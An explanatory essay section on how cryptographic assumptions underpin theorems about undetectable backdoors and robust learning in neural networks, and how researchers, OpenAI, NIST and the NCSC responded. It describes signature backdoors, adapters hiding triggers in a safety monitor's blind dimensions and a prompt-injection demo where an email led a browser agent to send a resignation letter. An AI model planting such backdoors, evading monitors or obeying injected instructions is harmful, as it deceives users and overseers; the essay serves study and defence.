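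Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had told operators of national security systems to speed up the same transition immediately. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that officials saw no immediate threat.

The companies did not name the affected algorithms. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Cloudflare's head, Matthew Prince, who had been briefed and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) describes a cryptographer's narrower guess that the problem lies in 256-bit elliptic curves, based on the agency's list of algorithms to check. In March 2027, Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities that use one such curve, which fits this guess but does not confirm it.

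If advances in factoring weaken RSA, the task that Bubeck and colleagues built from the Blum–Blum–Shub generator can no longer be assumed to be hard. The version by Degwekar and colleagues would still work, because it can use any one-way function.

A weakness in 256-bit curves would also affect the most compact signature backdoors, because 512-bit signatures typically come from these curves. Anyone who read the public key in the network could then forge signatures and use the backdoor. Snoogle, the dishonest trainer, would need another signature scheme, and the post-quantum ones have longer signatures. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, each colour value can hold at most about 4 bits, so a CIFAR-10 image has room for roughly 12,000 bits. A signature from the lattice scheme FN-DSA would fit, at about 5,300 bits. SLH-DSA, a standard that relies only on hash functions, needs at least 62,848 bits and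 would require a larger image.

The next assumption, that LWE and related lattice problems are hard, is stronger because it concerns particular problems with a lot of mathematical structure. AI-assisted attacks came close to it twice in 2026, but neither affected the versions used in the robustness theorems.

The attack in July was on HAWK, a signature scheme that the US standards institute NIST was considering. HAWK relies on the Lattice Isomorphism Problem, roughly the problem of finding the rotation that turns one lattice into another. Anthropic explains that Mythos found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited before. The attack still takes exponential time, but HAWK's keys would have to be twice as long to give the same security. According to Aumasson, a version designed for 128 bits of security now has at most 108, so an attack takes about a million times less computation.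 The Hacker News (2026) reports that HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme on 29 July. One of them, Léo Ducas, told Leiden University (2026) that they had wanted to explore a completely new direction. None of the theorems in the table depends on the Lattice Isomorphism Problem.

The November algorithm comes closer, because it solves some versions of LWE. However, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that it exploits the algebraic structure that designers add to lattices to make encryption faster. The CLWE backdoor and the random first layer of Bogdanov and colleagues use independent Gaussian numbers without this structure. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and CIRG regards the other results in the papers as evidence that unstructured lattices are secure. *In the age of AI and quantum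 computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) also concludes that unstructured lattices are unaffected. Goldwasser has a stake in the question, having co-written the original backdoor theorems and co-founded a company that sells homomorphic encryption, but this conclusion agrees with CIRG's.

Planted clique is a different kind of assumption because theorists have long known a quasi-polynomial algorithm for it. In a random network of n people in which each pair is acquainted with probability one half, groups of mutual acquaintances larger than about 2·log₂ n almost never occur by chance. The algorithm can therefore look for a hidden group by checking every set of people slightly larger than that. For 1,000 people, this means checking more than 10^41 sets, which is impractical. Still, because the algorithm is quasi-polynomial, proofs based on planted clique can rule out little more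 than polynomial-time tests. No widely used encryption relies on the problem, so the announcements of November and December do not concern it.

Obfuscation is the strongest assumption in the table. In 2021, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to build it from several better-known assumptions, including one about bilinear maps, which in practice come from special elliptic curves. A general weakness in elliptic curves could therefore undermine their construction, but a weakness limited to the 256-bit curves used on the internet might not. A large quantum computer would also break it. Breaking this construction would not prove that obfuscation is impossible, because other constructions could still be secure.

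### If lattice problems became easy

If someone found an efficient algorithm for unstructured lattices that runs on ordinary computers, a tester could apply it to the vectors gᵢ of a network with random Fourier features, find the thin layers in which they lie and recover the key. CLWE backdoors would then be detectable, but only by the discoverers if they kept the algorithm secret. Such secrecy is realistic, since Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding the methods behind their December findings.

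The data gap, the theorems on VC classes and the SQ bound would all still hold, but the SQ bound would be weaker evidence that robust learning is hard. Without support from the similar CLWE problem, the task of Bubeck and colleagues might be easy for other kinds of algorithm, as parity is.

The backdoors of Bogdanov and colleagues would remain statistically hidden, because that guarantee also covers tests with unlimited time. But the trainer would no longer be the only one able to use the backdoor, since anyone could search the first layer for a vector that it maps almost to zero. Finding such a vector would not prove that the trainer had cheated, because honest matrices contain them too, and it would no longer prove ownership of the model. Any attacker could also produce collisions in honestly trained networks of this type.

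Bogdanov and colleagues wrote in July that neural networks had not compromised any standardised cryptographic primitive and that nobody expected them to. The December statement makes that expectation harder to defend, although it does not affect the lattice problems behind their theorem.

If all one-way functions failed, the damage would be far greater, removing the signature schemes, the hard task of Degwekar and colleagues, and the protection that Garg and colleagues built from signatures. A backdoor could still be undetectable to a tester who can only query the model. The simple checksum version needs no assumption for this, because each query rules out only one of the 2^n possible secrets.

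## What practitioners took from the theorems

The backdoor theorems have changed how some researchers design attacks and defences, mostly since the start of 2026. They have had much less visible effect on what companies and governments expect. Most people who build and attack models were already pessimistic about robustness, because they had watched many defences fail.

### A slow start

Goldwasser and colleagues announced their backdoor theorems in 2022. In *Finding vulnerabilities in machine learning* (2022), an article from the Institute for Advanced Study, Or Zamir said that people had not thought completely undetectable backdoors were possible. In 2023, Aleksander Mądry told Quanta Magazine that the result was no surprise. In his view, it justified intuitions that the field already had but had never firmly established.

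The two accounts are compatible. By 2022 researchers had seen many detectors fail, so they had reason to suspect that well-hidden backdoors would keep evading detection. The theorem went further, because it covers every efficient detector. But for someone who already shared Mądry's intuition, it mainly added confidence.

Zamir also drew a practical conclusion, telling the IAS that it is "inherently dangerous" to let somebody else train a network and then use it as received. Few people seem to have acted on this. Choudhary and colleagues noted in May 2026 that anyone can still publish a model on Hugging Face without restriction, and everyone else can download it immediately.

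According to Choudhary and colleagues, researchers who study backdoors by experiment also kept testing new attacks against particular detectors and did not adopt the white-box construction. A likely reason is that the construction works only for networks with one hidden layer and random weights, which few people use. Extending the proofs to deep networks is hard because every layer affects the next, and Mądry told Quanta Magazine that this makes it far more annoying to prove anything. The difficulty of building the backdoor was probably not the reason, since Collins and colleagues later built it with standard software.

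### Attacks and defences built on the theorems

The data gap changed practice first, by encouraging researchers to add unlabelled and generated images to adversarial training. The backdoor theorems took longer to affect experimental work. In 2023 Zamir suggested starting from backdoors that are provably undetectable in simple networks and adapting them to deep ones by experiment. Two groups, Choudhary et al. and Eggen et al., did something like this in 2026, starting from the sparse PCA construction. They disagreed about which clean model a backdoored model should be compared with. That question comes from the cryptographers' definition of undetectability, whereas earlier papers had mostly reported which detectors their backdoors evaded.

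Choudhary and colleagues concluded that the field should invest in mitigation instead of relying on detection. They cite Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues' work on oblivious defence as an example. However, neither that work nor further training on clean images yet offers a reliable way to clean a downloaded image classifier.

The clearest example of a defence that the theorems helped to shape comes from the software company Red Hat. *ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, 2026) studies adapters, small sets of extra weights that specialise a language model for some job. A publisher may want to keep an adapter's weights secret, and a user may not trust the publisher. Suppose the user runs a safety monitor that reads part of the model's internal state. In GPT-2, an early language model, this state has 768 dimensions, and a monitor that reads the queries and keys of one attention head cannot detect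 changes in 640 of them. An adapter could respond to a hidden signal in those 640 dimensions without the signal changing what the monitor reads.

Looking for unusual activity in the blind dimensions doesn't help detect backdoors, because honest adapters use those dimensions too. In Dahlem and Vieira's tests, honest and backdoored adapters overlapped on every measure of this activity. They cite the undetectability theorems as a reason to think the overlap isn't just a weakness of their tests. Their solution is to build the adapter so that it can't read the blind dimensions.

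Write M for the matrix that turns the internal state x into what the monitor sees. An ordinary adapter computes BAx, where A selects what the adapter reads and B turns this into an output. In ServeGuard, the publisher picks a matrix C and sets A = CM. If a signal δ is invisible to the monitor, then Mδ = 0, so

BAδ = BCMδ = 0

and the adapter does not react to it. The publisher then supplies a zero-knowledge proof that A has this form, which convinces the user without revealing A. In tests, making a proof took between 6 and 48 seconds and checking one took about a third of a second at most. On a language model with half a billion weights, the restricted adapters kept 98% to 99% of their usefulness.

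The proof covers only signals that the monitor cannot read. A publisher could still hide a backdoor in the dimensions that the monitor does read, with no guarantee that the monitor would detect it. The user also has to trust the base model. The theorems were only part of the motivation, since the basic argument about blind dimensions is linear algebra and needs no cryptographic assumption. They helped rule out the obvious alternative of looking for a better detector. This approach remained possible because the theorems limit attempts to tell clean models from backdoored ones but do not prevent a publisher from proving that an adapter has a particular structure.

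The theorems led Kaneko to ask whether attackers could hide the rule that triggers a backdoor as securely as a cryptographic key. If they could, some existing defences would be hopeless, because they try to reconstruct that rule. Kaneko proved that attackers can't do this for backdoors planted through false labels, which are the most common kind in research on language models. Most researchers who work on those backdoors therefore have no reason to give up on reconstruction, although they still need examples of the trigger.

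All of this work is research, mostly from universities. There is little public evidence that the theorems have changed how any model library, cloud provider or bank checks models.

### Pessimism from broken defences

Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who are known for breaking other people's defences, are among the most pessimistic researchers in the field. In a position paper with two colleagues (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025), they argue that adversarial machine learning for language models is not making any progress. Even "toy" problems such as robustness to small perturbations remain largely unsolved, and they consider the newer problems worse because these are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. For example, a small perturbation has an exact definition, but people disagree about what counts as a harmful answer from a chatbot. They support their argument with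 examples from several research areas and the field's history of weak evaluations.

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts over 50 defences from leading machine learning conferences that later attacks bypassed. Athalye and colleagues broke some of these in 2018, before most of the theorems existed. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini presented this record of broken defences to AI alignment researchers as a "cautionary tale" for their own field.

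*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* also predicted that the same pattern was unlikely with language models, because attacks on them require so many resources that few outsiders would test published defences. That would have been bad too, because weak defences would have gone undetected. But in October 2025 Milad Nasr, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues broke 12 recent defences for language models, although the original evaluations of most of them had found almost no successful attacks.

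For someone deciding whether to rely on a new defence, the failure of fifty similar ones is better evidence about real models than most of the hardness theorems, which show that tasks that theorists designed are hard to learn robustly. Those failures do not prove that the new defence will fail.

Companies and security agencies have reached similar conclusions about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI system will read. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes training a language model to attack the company's own browser agent. In one demonstration, the attacking model wrote an email telling the agent to send the user's resignation letter to their chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the letter.

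OpenAI retrains the agent on the attacks it finds. This is adversarial training in a new setting, and the idea goes back to experimental work on images, not to the hardness theorems. The company expects attacks to become harder and more expensive, but thinks prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, will probably never be fully solved. It says the nature of the problem makes firm guarantees difficult, and cites no theorem.

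In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a more specific reason. In SQL injection, an older type of attack, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for data, such as a name. Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, so nothing inside it enforces the difference. David C therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

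This argument is about how current models work and might not apply to a different architecture. For now, David C advises developers to limit what a successful attack can do. For example, a model that reads emails from strangers should have no more privileges than those strangers. A system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. Bubeck and colleagues' first explanation, that no robust classifier exists, would lead to much the same advice, but David C's reasoning does not depend on which of their explanations is right.

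### Official guidance on theoretical limits

The US standards institute NIST discusses theorems in its guide to attacks on machine learning, *Adversarial Machine Learning*. When NIST announced an earlier edition, it warned that developers have "no foolproof defense". In the current edition, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) write that fully robust systems "may be mathematically impossible without additional assumptions". They add that most defences have only experimental support and may fail against new attacks.

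Their section on theoretical limits relies on two results. Fang and colleagues showed that no detector can reliably recognise inputs unlike those a model was trained for if they overlap with ordinary ones. Tramèr proved that detecting adversarial examples is about as hard as classifying them correctly. Neither result is about how much data or computing time robust learning requires.

Tramèr's argument starts with a classifier and a detector that together withstand changes of size ε, meaning that they either reject a changed input or label it correctly. It uses them to build a classifier that withstands changes of size ε/2. Given an image that an attacker has changed by at most ε/2, the new classifier searches all images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label. The search always finds an image because the original is in range. Any image it finds is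 within ε of the original, so the label is correct.

Vassilev and colleagues call detection and robust classification equivalent without mentioning that the search may take exponential time. The argument therefore does not exclude an efficient detector for a task where efficient robust classification is impossible. The theorems on computational hardness concern this distinction between what exists and what someone can compute.

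The guide cites the backdoor theorems in a section on supply chains. Vassilev and colleagues write that such backdoors, if they prove practical, would seriously challenge risk management and make guarding against insiders more important. But they call the backdoors "information-theoretically" undetectable, meaning undetectable even with unlimited computing power. Goldwasser and colleagues proved only that no efficient test can find them. The term fits Bogdanov and colleagues' later construction better, because its guarantee also covers inefficient tests.

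Most cryptography in use is secure only against attackers with limited computing power, and its security depends on problems that experts have tried and failed to solve. Vassilev and colleagues overlook this when they contrast machine learning with modern cryptography, which they state often relies on algorithms with information-theoretic security. Cryptographers, like machine learning researchers, rely on a record of attacks, but they have built theirs over decades of work on a small number of problems, while each new defence in machine learning tends to start with no record.

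The guide makes one practical recommendation that rests on theory. Vassilev and colleagues cite two results: that if a language model has any chance of some unwanted behaviour, some prompt will trigger it, and that no model-based detector can block every forbidden output. They conclude that organisations should still test models before release, because testing makes attacks harder, but that high-stakes uses may need other safeguards.

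In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Apostol Vassilev, the guide's first author, later extended Gödel's incompleteness theorem to the rules that restrict an AI system. Gödel showed, roughly, that no finite set of axioms can settle every question in arithmetic. According to NIST's June 2026 announcement, Vassilev's proof shows that no finite set of such rules withstands every adversarial prompt. The result can only concern systems that answer some prompts, because a system that refuses every prompt is trivially safe.

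Like the concentration theorems about images, the proof shows that successful attacks exist but not how to find them. NIST recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating the defences, and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. Vassilev's aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have. This resembles the cryptographers' idea of security against limited attackers, but without a proof of how many resources an attack must require. OpenAI had described a similar aim six months earlier without any theorem, so the proof mainly gives a new justification for advice that practitioners were already following.

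In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) used cryptography to prove that, for some language models, a filter much weaker than the model it guards cannot catch every harmful prompt.

### Courses, workshops and funding

Some researchers worked on both theory and experiments from the start. Mądry co-wrote both the main paper on adversarial training and the paper containing the theorem on the data gap. Somesh Jha, a security researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, worked with Garg and colleagues on signed inputs in 2019 and with Choudhary and colleagues on hidden backdoors in 2026.

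In 2019, before the backdoor theorems appeared, the US defence research agency DARPA announced a programme called GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception). Its aims included theoretical foundations and new defences, and it also paid for shared software to test those defences. Vassilev and colleagues credit DARPA and NIST with a second programme, TrojAI, which develops methods to find deliberately planted backdoors. Such work is still useful despite the theorems, because many attackers will use cruder backdoors that a good detector can find.

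In 2024 Goldwasser spoke at the OpenAI Forum, where the company brings together outside experts. The invitation shows that people at OpenAI were interested in this research, but not that they changed anything because of it. The company's 2025 account of prompt injection does not mention the theorems.

By spring 2026 the subject had its own course at MIT, in which Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan describe cryptography as "a playbook for building trust on untrusted platforms". They gave two lectures on backdoors, two on alignment, and others on watermarks, privacy and proofs about a model's behaviour. Students needed a background in both algorithms and machine learning. The teaching assistant, Neekon Vafa, co-wrote the paper on statistically undetectable backdoors.

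In June the theory conference STOC held a three-day workshop in Salt Lake City, *The Role of Theory in Trustworthy & Interpretable AI* (2026). In the announcement, the organisers acknowledge that generative AI has advanced largely without drawing on the foundations that theorists had developed. They argue that cryptography, learning theory and related subjects now provide practical tools. Their list of questions includes how to verify whether an AI system produced a text and how to trace a model's behaviour to its training data. The list does not include small perturbations of images, so theorists too seem to be moving on to other problems.

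### The sceptics' case and the theorists' reply

One reason for scepticism is that the hard tasks are artificial and the strongest backdoor theorems cover only certain networks. Sceptics can also question the threat itself. Hyrum Anderson, another author of NIST's guide, co-wrote "Real attackers don't compute gradients" (2022), which argues that real attackers mostly use simple tactics, and that companies have therefore not made defences against adversarial examples a priority.

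The best-known physical attacks also differ from the mathematical model. Vassilev and colleagues mention self-driving cars that swerved into the wrong lane, stop signs that were misclassified as speed limit signs, and glasses that caused face recognition errors. People can usually see the markings or the glasses but don't realise what effect they will have on a model. A theorem about changes of 8/255 to each colour value does not directly apply to these attacks.

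However, attackers may use simple tactics only because those still work. OpenAI's attacking model can already plan attacks that take the agent through dozens of steps. As such tools become cheaper, attackers will need less expertise to use complicated methods. The restriction to small changes also matters less for backdoors, since a dishonest trainer can choose any part of the input that a client is unlikely to inspect.

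Another common objection is human vision, which suggests that an efficient robust classifier for photographs exists, though not that a machine can find one from examples. Evolution shaped vision over hundreds of millions of years, so a newborn's brain does not start out like a network with random weights. In the hard tasks of Degwekar and colleagues, an efficient robust classifier also exists for anyone who has the key, but no efficient learner can find it. Human vision is therefore good evidence that robustness is possible, but weaker evidence that it can be learned efficiently. It has no bearing on backdoors, which even a robust classifier can contain.

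Ball and colleagues respond to the charge that their constructions are contrived by arguing that vulnerabilities in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. Their example is the 2016 attack on Ethereum, a system for running financial contracts as computer programs. The attacker stole over $60 million using a flaw that many had regarded as a theoretical curiosity. Yuval Ishai, a cryptographer at the Technion in Haifa, similarly told Quanta Magazine that most theoretical advances in cryptography eventually become relevant to practice.

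The random number generator Dual EC DRBG is a closer comparison than the Ethereum flaw, which was a programming error. In 2007 two researchers showed that whoever chose the generator's constants could have kept a secret key for predicting its output, but NIST did not withdraw the generator until 2014. Goldwasser and colleagues hide the same kind of backdoor in a network's random weights. But these examples were chosen because the theory turned out to matter, so they are not evidence of how often it does.

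The more important reply concerns definitions, which Vaikuntanathan (2026), in the abstract of a July talk, describes as one of cryptography's lasting contributions because they let people reason precisely about vague ideas such as privacy and security. Before cryptographers had good definitions, they designed and broke ciphers much as researchers now build and break defences for neural networks. A definition that covers every efficient attacker changes this, because it lets a designer prove that a scheme is secure if some well-studied problem is hard. In 1988 Goldwasser and two colleagues published the first digital signature scheme with such a proof.

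Cryptographers benefited from definitions because they could design schemes to satisfy them, using whatever mathematical problem made the proof work. But a company that needs to recognise traffic signs has to work with the signs and cameras that exist. So far, attackers have gained more from the new definitions than defenders. Someone who plants a signature backdoor knows that no efficient tester will find it by querying the model, whereas defenders have guarantees only against small changes or for data with more structure than photographs and text appear to have.
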